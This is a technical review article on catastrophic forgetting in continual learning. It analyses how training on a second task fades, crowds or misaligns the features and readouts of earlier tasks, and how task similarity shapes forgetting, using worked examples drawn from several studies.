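Some researchers describe forgetting as almost entirely a readout problem. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks without protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, but training a new linear head on the frozen network brought it back to 41.5%. They concluded that the knowledge had become inaccessible but had not been erased.

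The score of zero is less dramatic than it looks. Random guessing among the first task's ten classes would score 10%, so the network must have been choosing classes from later tasks. A head can do this just by scoring recent classes higher, whatever has happened to the features. The new head had an easier problem because it chose among only the ten original classes.

In a follow-up, *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026), Trivedi and Melwani measured how the last layer's activations for the first task moved. By the end, the main directions in which the activations varied had turned by 65 degrees on average. They also computed CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 if two sets of activations differ only by rotation and uniform scaling, and it fell to 0.49 in the last layer. The encoding had therefore changed shape as well as direction, as the Procrustes test of Anthes and colleagues would suggest.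 This contradicts Trivedi and Melwani's description of the change as "a rigid body motion", which would make it an example of the first constructed case.

Both reports are small studies, and their figures do not agree well. The follow-up used the same architecture and dataset but gives a final accuracy of 9.4% on the first task, compared with zero in the earlier report. The two reports are better evidence that a large rotation and a partly successful new head can occur together than for any particular percentage.

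### Movement that does no harm

Angles and distances can also be overestimates of the harm to the old task, because much of the movement in a layer may not affect the old readout. The banana example could include a third neuron that neither the readout for yellow nor the one for curved uses. If training on B changes the vector for yellow from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 5), the vector turns by 68 degrees and more than doubles in length. But the readout (½, 0, 0) still has an alignment of 1, and the old task is unaffected.

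In *Keep Moving* (2023), Anthes, Thorat and colleagues built a method on this idea. An output head for ten classes has ten weight vectors, which span at most ten of the layer's dimensions. They call these dimensions the readout's range, and every direction at right angles to them its null space. Changes in the null space do not change any γ of that head.

To show that the distinction matters causally, they trained a linear network with 11 hidden neurons on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. During training on the second set, they could separately scale down the parts of each weight update in the range of the first head and in its null space. When they blocked all updates in the range, the network remembered the first digits about as well as if they had frozen the hidden layer, and it learned the new digits as well as an unrestricted network. This makes sense because a head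 with five classes occupies at most five of the eleven dimensions, leaving at least six free. Restricting the null space as well made the network worse at the new digits and no better at the old ones.

Deep networks are harder to analyse in this way, because a change in an early layer reaches the output through many non-linear steps. Anthes and colleagues used the gradients of the old task's error to estimate which directions in each layer mattered to that task, and re-estimated them often during training. When they kept updates out of those directions in a convolutional network, it retained the old task almost completely but performed slightly worse on the new one. The estimate requires the old task's data, so it is mainly a tool for analysis.

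Movement within the range is not always harmful. Networks trained with replay stayed accurate on the first task even though their activations moved in both the range and the null space. Anthes and colleagues suggest that the old task's data may fill only part of the range, or that training on stored examples may push the changes in directions that preserve or even improve the old answers.

Misalignment is also hard to repair without old data, because fitting a new readout normally requires labelled examples of the old task. *LCA* (2026) proposes a workaround for networks whose frozen old heads no longer match the updated layers beneath them. It represents each class by a Gaussian distribution of activations and fine-tunes the heads to fit these distributions. Changing only the heads can correct rotation and rescaling but cannot undo repacking.

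### Readout degeneration is a different problem

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, use the similar-sounding term "readout degeneration" for a loss of the ability to learn *new* things. A language model's readout is a matrix W with one row for each token (a word or word piece). It turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token. During training, error signals pass backward through the same matrix. If g lists how much each token's score should rise or fall, the layers below receive Wᵀg.

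Suppose the model has to raise one token's score and lower another's, so g = (1, −1). If the rows of W for the two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the signal passed to the layers below, Wᵀg, is (1, −1), which is as strong as g. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the signal is only (0.2, −0.6). Ren and colleagues measure the signal's relative strength as the squared length of Wᵀg divided by the squared length of g, averaged over a task's data. In this example, the ratio is 1 for the first pair of rows and 0.2 for the second.

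Ren and colleagues continued training language models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text from PubMed. This score gradually fell for mathematics, programming and general question answering, but showed no comparable decline for PubMed. Later versions of the models also learned those three tasks more slowly. Resetting the readout to its original values restored part of the lost learning speed, and helped more where the score had fallen further (rank correlation 0.83). However, a reset also undoes every other change to the readout, so it does not isolate weak transmission as the cause. They call the readout an important source of the problem, but not the only one.

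How well a readout transmits new error signals does not determine whether it reads old features correctly. Slow learning on a third task is therefore not evidence that the network misreads the features it learned on the first.

### Telling the outcomes apart

The table below lists what can happen to task A's features if A's readout stays fixed during training on task B. Each row describes a pure case, in which the features matter for A and the movement is not confined to the null space of A's readout.

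| Outcome | Output accuracy | Probe accuracy | Capacity | Length | γ | Does a new readout repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept and readable** | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | No repair needed |
| **Rotated** (all vectors together) | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes, possibly in sign | Yes |
| **Rescaled** (vector grows) | Falls if the balance between features shifts | Unchanged, or higher if there is noise | Unchanged, or higher if it overlaps with others | Rises | Grows in proportion to length | Yes, but perhaps only partly in a crowded layer |
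| **Repacked** | Falls | Falls | Can stay the same or rise | Can stay the same or rise | Changes, possibly in sign | No, or only partly |
| **Crowded** (other vectors turn toward it) | Falls | Falls if the vectors are linearly dependent or there is noise | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged for this feature, but changes for the others | Yes if the vectors are linearly independent, at the cost of more noise |
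| **Faded** | Usually falls | Falls if there is noise or the layer is crowded | Falls if it overlaps with others, otherwise unchanged | Falls | Shrinks in proportion to length | Yes without noise in an uncrowded layer, otherwise partly |
| **Vanished** | Falls | Falls to what other features allow | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Two of the rows are easy to get wrong. When other vectors crowd a feature, its own γ does not change, because neither its vector nor the readout has moved. The error comes from the other features, whose γs for this readout have changed, so a researcher who tracks only the features that mattered most for task A will miss it. Probe accuracy can also stay well above chance after a feature vanishes, if other features predict the same labels. For example, a network that has lost yellow altogether may still recognise most bananas by their shape.

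## How training on a second task moves features and readouts

Whether a feature of task A ends up faded, crowded or misread depends on the steps gradient descent takes during task B. In a deep network, those steps change many layers of shared weights, which makes it hard to follow a single feature. In a paper first posted in January 2026, Masip and colleagues derive the steps for a model small enough to analyse by hand, which they call the feature-reader model.

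### The feature-reader model

The input is simply a list of feature activations, f₁ to fₙ, so there is no doubt about what the features are. The model encodes them in m neurons, with one feature vector for each feature, and a readout w turns the activation into a single number:

ŷ = w · (f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + fₙφₙ) = γ₁f₁ + γ₂f₂ + … + γₙfₙ

γᵢ = w · φᵢ is again the weight of feature i in the output. This model encodes its input in the same way as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, but it is trained to predict a label y, while theirs were trained to reconstruct the input. It learns task A with one readout and task B with a new one. During each task, training adjusts the current readout and all the feature vectors.

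Masip and colleagues assume that feature activations are never negative, that the list contains every feature that any of the tasks needs, and that each feature vector can move freely without moving the others. Their analysis depends most on the last of these simplifying assumptions.

### Deriving the updates

For a single input, the error on task B is ½(ŷ − y)², which changes at the rate ŷ − y as the output rises. If φᵢ moves by a small amount d, the output changes by fᵢ(w · d), because nothing else in the sum has changed. The steepest way to reduce the error is therefore to move φᵢ along w, by an amount proportional to −(ŷ − y)fᵢ. Averaged over task B's inputs, with step size η, the update is

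Δφᵢ = −η eᵢ w, where eᵢ is the average of (ŷ − y)fᵢ

If eᵢ is positive, the output tends to be too high when feature i is present, and the step reduces the feature's weight in the output. Replacing ŷ with the sum of the γⱼfⱼ splits eᵢ into two parts:

eᵢ = (γ₁Σᵢ₁ + γ₂Σᵢ₂ + … + γₙΣᵢₙ) − βᵢ

Both parts contain a property of task B's data:

- **Co-activation**, Σᵢⱼ, is the average of fᵢfⱼ. It is large if features i and j are often strongly present together. For a single feature, Σᵢᵢ is the average of its squared activation.
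- **Feature contribution**, βᵢ, is the average of y fᵢ. It is positive if the label tends to be positive when the feature is present.

The update for the readout follows in the same way. Moving w by d changes the output by a · d, where a is the activation, so

Δw = −η (e₁φ₁ + e₂φ₂ + … + eₙφₙ)

The paper's main theorem describes two updates during training on task B. Every feature vector moves along the same line, the direction of B's readout, and the readout moves along a weighted sum of the feature vectors. If the output is too low when a feature is present, that feature's vector and the readout move toward each other.

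Neither formula depends directly on task A. What the network learned on task A affects the updates only through the positions of the feature vectors, and perhaps of the readout, at the start of task B.

### A correlation is not a contribution

Masip and colleagues say βᵢ measures how predictive a feature is for the task. This is somewhat misleading, because βᵢ is only the average product of the feature and the label. If task B's label is f₂, and feature 1 often occurs with feature 2, then β₁ equals Σ₁₂, which is positive even though the label does not depend on feature 1.

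Irrelevant features also get a positive β when all features are independent, because activations are never negative. Suppose each feature is absent 90% of the time and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1, and the label is the sum of ten of these features. Then β is about 0.056 for each of the ten and 0.025 for every irrelevant feature, which is almost half as much.

Conversely, a feature can affect the label but have a β of zero. For example, if the label is f₁ − ½f₂, both features have a mean square of 1, and their co-activation is ½, then β₂ = ½ − ½ = 0.

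The update rule avoids this mistake in the long run because it depends on eᵢ, not on βᵢ alone. Training stops when every eᵢ is zero. Unless some features always occur in fixed combinations, this happens only when the γs equal the coefficients of a multiple regression of the label on the features. In that regression, an irrelevant feature has a coefficient of zero.

But the path there can be indirect. If all the γs start near zero, eᵢ starts near −βᵢ, so the first steps pull the irrelevant features toward the readout at almost half the speed of the relevant ones, and later steps push them away again. Below, "uninformative" therefore means that the regression coefficient is zero, whereas Masip and colleagues give the slightly different condition that β is about zero.

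### One training step

In a small example, two neurons represent two features, with values f₁ and f₂, along the directions φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0, 1). Task A's readout is (1, 0), so it returns f₁ exactly. Task B's label is f₂. The two features never occur together, and each has a mean square of 1. Task B's readout starts at w = (0.6, 0.8), and the step size is 0.1.

The readout gives the features the weights γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.8, whereas task B needs 0 and 1. Since Σ₁₂ = 0, the errors are e₁ = 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 and e₂ = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The two feature vectors then move as follows:

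φ₁ = (1, 0) − 0.1 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.964, −0.048)

φ₂ = (0, 1) + 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.012, 1.016)

This single gradient step causes all three kinds of damage. Feature 1 has faded, since its vector's length is now 0.965. The two vectors now overlap, with an inner product of about −0.037, which lowers feature 1's allocated capacity from 1 to 0.998. Task A's readout is slightly misaligned, since it now returns 0.964f₁ + 0.012f₂. The loss of capacity is tiny compared with the other two effects.

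The same step moves the readout to (0.54, 0.82). To first order, task B's error drops by the step size times the sum of the gradients' squared lengths. The readout's gradient contributes 0.4 to this sum, and the gradients of the two feature vectors together contribute another 0.4. So half of the improvement on task B comes from changing the readout, which does not affect task A, and the other half comes from changing the features, which does affect task A.

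### Where the feature vector ends up

The end of training is easiest to see if B's readout stays at (0.6, 0.8) and only the feature vectors move. In this example, each step closes a tenth of the gap between γ₁ and the weight that task B needs. By the end, φ₁ has moved along the readout's direction by the original gap divided by the readout's length (1 here). The table gives the result for four versions of task B that treat feature 1 differently.

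| Feature 1 in task B | γ₁ that B needs | Final φ₁ | Length | Weight of f₁ in A's readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never present | Any | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Present but uninformative | 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Same contribution as in A | 1 | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Reversed contribution | −1 | (0.04, −1.28) | 1.28 | 0.04 |

**Training does not move a feature that is never present.** If f₁ is zero on all of task B's inputs, Σ₁ⱼ and β₁ are zero, so e₁ = 0 and the vector does not move. Masip and colleagues describe the best case as one where the two tasks use entirely different features. Task A's outputs then stay exactly the same, as long as it has its own head and training uses no weight decay, which shrinks even vectors that receive no gradient.

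The allocated capacity of A's features can still fall in this case, because B's feature vectors may turn toward theirs. This doesn't harm task A, because those B features never appear in task A's inputs. It could matter later if a third task combines features from both.

**An uninformative feature fades only along the readout.** Training on task B stops the feature from disturbing the output by removing the part of φ₁ that points along w. Once φ₁ is at right angles to w, e₁ is zero and the push stops. Masip and colleagues point out that the loss does not reward maintaining such a feature's capacity. With a single readout, however, removing the rest of the feature would not lower the loss either.

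In the example, φ₂ ends at (0.12, 1.16) and the capacity of feature 1 falls to 0.64. A new readout, (1.45, −0.15), still recovers f₁ exactly, but it amplifies noise almost 1.5 times as much as the old one did.

**A conflicting feature can survive but become almost unreadable.** Masip and colleagues describe the worst case as one where both tasks use the feature, but with contributions of opposite sign. In the last row of the table, the feature's vector gets longer, so the layer encodes the feature more strongly. But the vector also turns almost 90 degrees, so A's readout hardly detects it.

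### Does a reversed sign really matter?

In the table, reversing a feature's contribution is much worse than repeating it because of where the new readout starts. If the readout starts at (−0.6, −0.8) instead, the last two rows swap results. Reversing the contribution then takes φ₁ to (1.24, 0.32), and repeating it takes φ₁ to (0.04, −1.28).

In general, if task B gets a new head with random starting weights, reversing all of A's labels should do exactly as much damage to A, on average, as repeating them. Reversing both the labels and the starting readout flips the signs of both eᵢ and w, so their product stays the same and every feature vector follows the same path as before. A random new head is equally likely to start in either of two opposite directions, so the average damage is the same for both sets of labels. Reversing the labels does more damage than repeating them if the new head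 starts close to the old one, for instance as a copy of it, or if the tasks share a head.

Masip and colleagues found more forgetting with reversed than with repeated contributions when they varied task similarity. Random heads that favour neither sign can't produce that difference, so the heads' initialization or some other detail of the experiment must have mattered.

No choice of head can avoid a conflict when task B needs a different combination of features and the layer has no room for both combinations. Suppose there is one neuron, with φ₁ = φ₂ = 1, and task A's label is f₁ + f₂. Task B's label is f₁ − f₂, and its readout also starts at 1. The two features again never occur together, and each has a mean square of 1. Then e₁ = 1 − 1 = 0 and e₂ = 1 + 1 = 2, so φ₁ stays at 1 while φ₂ falls through zero to −1.

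In this case, the repacking described earlier follows directly from the update rule. The layer now encodes only the difference between the features, while task A requires their sum. Training the readout as well leads to the same final vectors.

### When the readout learns too

In practice, B's readout trains at the same time as the features. In the two-neuron example, when both use the same step size, φ₁ ends at about (0.85, −0.28) instead of (0.64, −0.48). Feature 1 keeps a capacity of about 0.90 instead of 0.64, and A's readout still gives it a weight of 0.85. Feature 1 moves less because B's readout also shifts away from it.

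In one version of their paper, Masip and colleagues argue more generally that an analysis with a fixed readout overestimates forgetting, because an adapting readout makes part of the change that the features would otherwise have to make. This is plausible for the total movement of the features, but it does not hold for every feature. Suppose φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the readout starts at (0, 1) and the label is still f₂. Then γ₁ is zero, as task B requires, so φ₁ never moves if the readout is fixed.

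If the readout is trained, its first step moves it toward φ₂, to (0.012, 1.016). Because φ₁ and φ₂ overlap, this raises γ₁ to 0.012, and training pushes φ₁ away from the next step on. Training the readout can therefore disturb a feature that would not have changed with a fixed readout, most likely in a crowded layer.

### More readouts leave fewer safe directions

Most networks have more than one output. With p readouts, the update for a feature vector is the sum of p terms, one along each readout:

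Δφᵢ = −η (eᵢ₁w₁ + eᵢ₂w₂ + … + eᵢₚwₚ)

Training leaves an uninformative feature unchanged only if its vector is at right angles to every readout. In an m-dimensional space, one readout leaves m − 1 dimensions where this is possible, and p linearly independent readouts leave only m − p. According to Masip and colleagues, this puts unavoidable pressure on the features, and training compresses them toward whatever space remains.

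In a layer with m neurons, p fixed readouts that point in random directions remove, on average, a share p/m of the squared length of every uninformative feature vector. With 20 neurons, five readouts leave 75% of the squared length, which is about 87% of the length. Ten readouts leave about 71% of the length, and 20 leave nothing.

The losses compound over a sequence of tasks. A feature that is present but uninformative in four later tasks, each with five new random readouts, keeps about 0.75⁴ = 32% of its squared length, or 56% of its length.

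Task B constrains informative features in the same way. Each task B readout requires a particular γ for feature i, which gives one equation that φᵢ must satisfy. With m independent readouts, there are as many equations as neurons, so task B determines the final position of φᵢ, regardless of where it was after task A.

### What a shared head adds

So far each task has had its own head. In class-incremental learning, all classes share one, and the rows that belong to A's classes keep producing scores while the network trains on B. No example of an A class appears during that time, so the target for these scores is always zero. For each old class, the update for φᵢ then contains an extra term:

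−η × (average of s fᵢ) × w_old

Here w_old is the old class's row in the head, and s is the old class's score on task B's inputs. The term affects every feature present in B as long as s is non-zero.

Suppose task A included bananas and task B includes yellow taxis. The taxis activate the feature for yellow, which raises the banana score, but the target for that score is zero. Assume that the vector for yellow and the row for "banana" are both (1, 0), and that yellow is the only feature present and has a mean square of 1. One step of size 0.1 then changes both the vector and the row to (0.9, 0), so the weight of yellow in the banana score falls from 1 to 0.81. If task A had its own head, the row would have stayed at (1, 0).

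With squared error, this term pulls old scores toward zero, so it raises negative ones, even though Masip and colleagues call it suppressive.

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy instead. This error function first converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and then penalises a low probability for the correct class. The extra term has the same form, but with the old class's probability p in place of its score:

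−η × (average of p fᵢ) × w_old

When a network trains on examples of new classes, cross-entropy pushes each old class's score down in proportion to that class's probability. A probability is never negative, so the push is never upward, but it can be very weak. With one old class and one new class, if the new class's score is 5 points higher, the old class has a probability of 0.7% and the push almost disappears. The push is strong if the old class's score is 5 points higher, because its probability is then 99.3%.

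For this reason, Masip and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may cause milder forgetting than squared error if the network can separate the classes and is confident about the new ones. This condition typically fails at the start of task B, because the rows for the new classes are untrained and the network may assign most of the probability to old classes. The suppression is therefore strongest in the first steps and fades as the network learns the new classes. Some training methods leave old classes out of the error during task B, which removes the term.

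A shared head also protects features that are absent from task B less well. Suppose an old feature's vector and the old class's row are both (1, 0), and task B contains only a new feature with the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a mean square of 1. The row gives the new feature a score of 0.6, so one step of squared-error training moves the row to (0.964, −0.048). The old feature's vector has not moved, but its weight in the old class's score has dropped from 1 to 0.964.

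### A test with 80 features

To test the analysis, Masip and colleagues trained the model on five tasks in sequence. It had 80 features, 20 neurons and five readouts for each task. Every feature was absent 90% of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Each task used a random subset of the features, with random positive and negative contributions. Each task had 100,000 examples, which the model went through 10,000 times. The results are averages over five runs.

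In the "full" condition, all 80 features could appear in every task. In the "none" condition, the researchers set the features that belonged to other tasks to zero, so no two tasks shared an active feature. They scored forgetting by measuring the fraction by which a quantity had dropped since the end of training on each earlier task, then averaging over those tasks. A score of 1 means the quantity has fallen to zero, and a negative score means it has grown.

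When the tasks shared no features, the model did not forget, as the update rule predicts. Masip and colleagues report that the model lost all accuracy on earlier tasks when the tasks shared all their features, although it lost less at the same degree of sharing in their comparison of task similarities. The old features lost capacity mainly because they faded, and overlap did not increase until the last task. The γs of the old readouts also fell, as they must when feature vectors shrink.

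Fading probably dominated in the "full" condition because many of task A's features were uninformative in task B. All features were present in every task, but each task used only some of them, and the update rule shortens uninformative features. The "full" condition therefore mixes the uninformative and conflicting cases, so its results do not isolate the effect of conflict.

The two conditions also differ in more than how many features the tasks share. With 80 features, each present 10% of the time, an average input in the "full" condition contains eight active features. If the "none" condition divided the features evenly, each task had 16 features and an average input contained 1.6 active ones. Each task would then also have been easier for the model in the "none" condition, because 16 feature vectors fit into 20 neurons without overlap.

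The model's 20 neurons may also be too few for the "full" condition. If each of the 25 readouts has to return its own random combination of the same 80 features, the model would need at least 25 neurons to get all of them exactly right, even if it trained on all five tasks at once. The "none" condition does not have this limit, because different tasks can reuse the same neurons for features that never occur together. Some of the forgetting under full sharing may therefore come from having too few neurons rather than from the order of training. Training a model on all the tasks together would show how much.

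Masip and colleagues also varied the number of readouts per task under full sharing. More readouts led to a greater loss of capacity, through both overlap and fading, which is consistent with the argument about m − p safe directions. But under the same reading of the set-up, five tasks with more than four readouts each require more than 20 independent combinations. Adding readouts therefore both increased the demands on the layer and reduced the safe space, and either could explain the result.

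The experiment also differed from the theorem in using Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so a feature vector no longer moves exactly along the readout, and a small but consistent gradient can have nearly as much effect as a large one. An absent feature still gets a gradient of zero, so the result for separate features also holds with Adam.

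### When feature vectors are not free to move

In a real network, the feature vectors are not weights. They result from weights that many features share, and a change made for one feature also moves others. The effect is easy to calculate for a single linear layer. Suppose the previous layer encodes feature i with the vector uᵢ, and a weight matrix V produces the next layer's activation. Then φᵢ = Vuᵢ, and gradient descent can change only V. For any feature k, this gives

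Δφₖ = −η (e₁ u₁·uₖ + e₂ u₂·uₖ + … + eₙ uₙ·uₖ) w

The feature-reader model is the special case in which the vectors in the previous layer all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so only eₖ remains in the brackets. Otherwise, every feature with a non-zero error also pushes the features whose vectors overlapped with its own in the previous layer.

This matters most for features that never appear in task B, which would otherwise be protected. Suppose the worked step includes such a feature, feature 3, whose vector in the previous layer has an inner product of 0.5 with that of feature 1 and 0 with that of feature 2. Its error e₃ is zero, but its vector still moves by −0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.018, −0.024), half as far as φ₁ moves. Absence from task B therefore protects a feature only if its encoding in the layer below does not overlap with the encodings of features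 that are present. In superposition, few features meet this condition exactly.

The direction of movement depends less on the assumption. Every vector in the formula still moves only along w, task B's readout, so training on task B still shrinks the components of uninformative features along that readout. Non-linear functions such as the ReLU complicate this. A neuron that outputs zero for an input passes no gradient back, so the movement then follows only part of w.

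Safe directions are harder to count in a deep network. The next layer may have at least as many neurons as the current one, and if each neuron counts as a readout, m − p is zero or negative and no direction is safe. But if the later layers are linear, error signals from the network's final outputs reach the current layer along at most as many directions as there are outputs. A two-class task can then disturb at most two directions, however wide the layers in between are. With non-linear layers, these directions differ from input to input, and the number of safe directions lies somewhere between the two counts. Masip and colleagues also expect depth to make fading worse, because any single layer can shrink a feature, whereas keeping its direction requires coordination across all layers.

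The other two assumptions rule out some kinds of forgetting. Since the activations fᵢ are part of the input, a feature in this model always responds to the same pattern. In a real network, training on taxis could make the feature for yellow respond only to yellow *metal* without moving its vector. And since the list of features is complete from the start, the model cannot form a new feature by merging or splitting old ones. Masip and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing their assumptions would complicate the analysis, but hope the qualitative conclusions would still hold.

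## Which pairs of tasks cause the most forgetting

In the feature-reader model, training on task B does no damage to task A if the two tasks share no features. If B repeats A, the features also survive, although their vectors may grow. Tasks of intermediate similarity might therefore cause the most forgetting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu found this pattern in image classifiers trained on pairs of tasks built from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2020). Lee, Goldt and Saxe reproduced it in two-layer networks (*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, 2021).

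### One input per task

A linear model with a single weight vector w is enough to produce such a peak. The model's answer to an input x is w · x. Tasks A and B have one input each, x_A and x_B, both of length 1 and separated by an angle θ. Suppose some weight vector w* of length 1 gives the right answer to both, so the tasks do not conflict. The weights start at zero, and training on an input moves them only along the direction of that input.

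1. Training on A moves w along x_A until the answer is right. The remaining difference u = w* − w is then at right angles to x_A.
2. When training on B begins, the answer to x_B is wrong by x_B · u. Since u is at right angles to x_A and no longer than 1, this error is at most sin θ.
3. Training on B corrects the error by adding (x_B · u)x_B to the weights. This also changes the answer to x_A, by (x_B · u) cos θ.

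The answer to x_A was right before training on B, so the whole change is an error. In the worst case, the squared error on A is

cos²θ sin²θ

Forgetting is zero when the angle between the two tasks' inputs is 0 or 90 degrees, about 0.19 at 30 and 60 degrees, and largest at 45 degrees, where it is 0.25. In an example at 45 degrees, x_A = (1, 0), x_B = (0.71, 0.71) and w* = (0, 1), so the correct outputs are 0 for A and 0.71 for B. The weights are still (0, 0) after training on A, and training on B moves them to (0.5, 0.5). The model then outputs 0.5 for x_A instead of 0, a squared error of 0.25.

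Very similar and very different tasks both cause little forgetting. When θ is small, a model trained on A already gets B nearly right, so B requires only a small correction. When θ is near 90 degrees, the correction can be large, but it hardly changes the model's output on x_A. At 45 degrees, the correction is fairly large and most of it carries over to the output on x_A.

The feature vectors stay fixed in this model. Its inputs can represent the activations of a frozen layer, and w can represent a readout that both tasks share. All the forgetting then comes from readout misalignment, and refitting the readout on task A would repair it.

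### Many inputs, and many tasks

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, prove the general result for tasks with many inputs, if each task leaves some of the model's weights undetermined and a single weight vector solves all the tasks. The inputs of each task span a subspace, and the principal angles between two subspaces describe their relative orientation. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen.

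After one pass through both tasks, the worst-case forgetting is half the largest value of cos²θ sin²θ over these angles θ. The factor of one half appears because Evron and colleagues average the error over both tasks, and the error on B is zero. Forgetting is zero for every set of labels only if each angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

In this model, two tasks can share exactly half of their input directions and still cause no forgetting, as long as the other half are at right angles. Most people would call such tasks moderately similar. Forgetting comes from partly aligned directions, which an overall similarity score may not reveal.

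The most harmful angle also changes if training alternates between the tasks. After ten rounds of A and B, it is about 13 degrees instead of 45, and the worst-case forgetting has dropped from 0.125 to about 0.009. At small angles, each round closes only a little of the remaining gap to w*, so a small error persists for many rounds. Doan and co-authors concluded from a related analysis that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound in that analysis, since more similar tasks cause more forgetting only after several rounds.

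A sequence of tasks can cause a lot of forgetting even if each task causes little forgetting of the one before it. Suppose the input turns by one degree from each task to the next, until after 90 steps it is at right angles to the first. A single step causes a squared error of at most 0.0003 on the previous task, but after all 90, the squared error on the first task can reach 0.97. If the network had trained on the last task immediately after the first, that error would have been zero.

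Each small step turns the remaining difference from w* a little and barely shortens it. By the last task, this difference points along the first input. Evron and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the average error can come arbitrarily close to its maximum in a long enough sequence without repeated tasks.

### When the answers differ too

A single w* for both tasks rules out conflict, because identical inputs must then have identical answers. Without this assumption, let the right answers be y_A and y_B. The same three steps give a squared error on A of

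cos²θ (y_B − y_A cos θ)²

If both answers are 1, the error peaks at 60 degrees, where it is only 1/16. If y_A is 1 and y_B is −1, the error rises steadily as the inputs become more alike, reaching 4 when they are identical. Similar inputs therefore cause little forgetting only if they require similar answers.

Lee and colleagues illustrate feature similarity and readout similarity with two pairs of image tasks. Classifying digits as odd or even and classifying them as above 4 or not have high feature similarity but low readout similarity, because both tasks could use the same features but must combine them differently. Counting blue squares and counting red circles have low feature similarity but high readout similarity, because the tasks require different features, but a network can count the shapes in the same way once it has detected them.

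In *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, Hiratani (2024) varied these two similarities independently. Each example in his model starts as a short list of random numbers. One random matrix turns this list into a much longer input, and another turns it into the target output. The second task has new matrices. The correlation between the old and new input matrices is the feature similarity, ρ_a, and the correlation between the old and new output matrices is the readout similarity, ρ_b. Both range from 0 to 1.

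A single linear map learns both tasks in turn. Hiratani calls this task-incremental learning, but the network has no separate heads, so the tasks share all of its weights. After the second task, the average error on the first is

ρ_a² (1 − 2ρ_a ρ_b + ρ_a²)

on a scale where an untrained network, which always outputs zero, has an error of 1. The one-input model gives exactly this formula if cos θ is replaced by ρ_a and the squared error is averaged over answers with a mean square of 1 and a correlation of ρ_b.

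| Feature similarity | Unrelated readouts (ρ_b = 0) | Half-similar readouts (ρ_b = 0.5) | Identical readouts (ρ_b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last column peaks in the middle. By this formula, forgetting peaks at an intermediate feature similarity only if the readout similarity is above about 0.94. Below that, more similar features always mean more forgetting.

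The peak at 45 degrees in the earlier derivation fits this pattern. If w* is equally likely to point in any direction, the answers to two inputs are as similar as the inputs, so ρ_b equals ρ_a. The formula then becomes ρ_a²(1 − ρ_a²), which is cos²θ sin²θ. Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity because the readouts become more similar along with the features.

With identical features and unrelated readouts, the error on the first task is 2, twice that of an untrained network. The network still produces large outputs for the old inputs, but they are unrelated to the correct ones, so outputting zero would give a smaller error. With identical features, the network does worse on the first task than an untrained one unless the readout similarity ρ_b is above 0.5.

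Hiratani found the same asymmetry in a version of the MNIST digit task. After training on a second task with shuffled pixels, and so different input features, the network still performed well on the first task. When the second task instead changed how the hidden variables determined the target output, performance on the first task fell below chance.

If high feature similarity causes forgetting, reducing that similarity should help even when the tasks stay the same. Hiratani analysed this by switching off a random subset of the inputs for each task. If a fraction α of the inputs stays on, αρ_a replaces ρ_a in the formula. With identical features and unrelated readouts, keeping half the inputs lowers the error on the first task from 2 to 0.31. However, it also makes related tasks help each other less. If the two tasks are identical, a network trained on the first would otherwise start the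 second with no error, but with half the inputs switched off for each task, it starts with an error of 0.25.

### Separate heads change the answer

Lee and colleagues trained a "student" network to match the outputs of one "teacher" network and then another. Each teacher has fixed weights, and its outputs are the correct answers for one task. The student keeps the same hidden layer when the task changes but has a separate head for each task. Inputs for both tasks come from the same random distribution, so the tasks differ only in their teachers.

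In the smallest version, each teacher had one hidden neuron and the student had two, enough to imitate both teachers perfectly. Feature similarity was the cosine of the angle between the teachers' incoming weight vectors. Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error throughout training, and these equations closely matched simulations with 10,000 inputs.

The student forgot most when the two teachers were partly similar. When the teachers were at right angles, it forgot nothing at first and only a little later. When they were identical, it forgot quickly at first but then recovered, and its error settled at a fairly low level. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can more easily assign a separate neuron to each teacher when the teachers are at right angles, and that partly similar teachers are harder to tell apart.

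Similarity also affected how well the student learned the second task. Students whose two teachers were similar improved faster at first but then got stuck. Only those with nearly perpendicular teachers learned the second task almost perfectly. A student starting from random weights would not have got stuck, so what the students had learned from the first teacher interfered with learning from the second.

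In these networks, "feature" has a slightly different meaning, the pattern that a hidden neuron responds to. Training on B can change that pattern, which cannot happen in the feature-reader model. A student neuron that drifts from one teacher's pattern toward the other's loses the old feature even if the direction in which the layer encodes it stays the same.

Lee and colleagues also varied readout similarity, which required teachers with many hidden neurons. Their equations no longer applied, so they used simulations. For most fixed values of one similarity, forgetting again peaked at an intermediate value of the other. Among task pairs whose two similarities had the same sum, forgetting was worst when the similarities were about equal.

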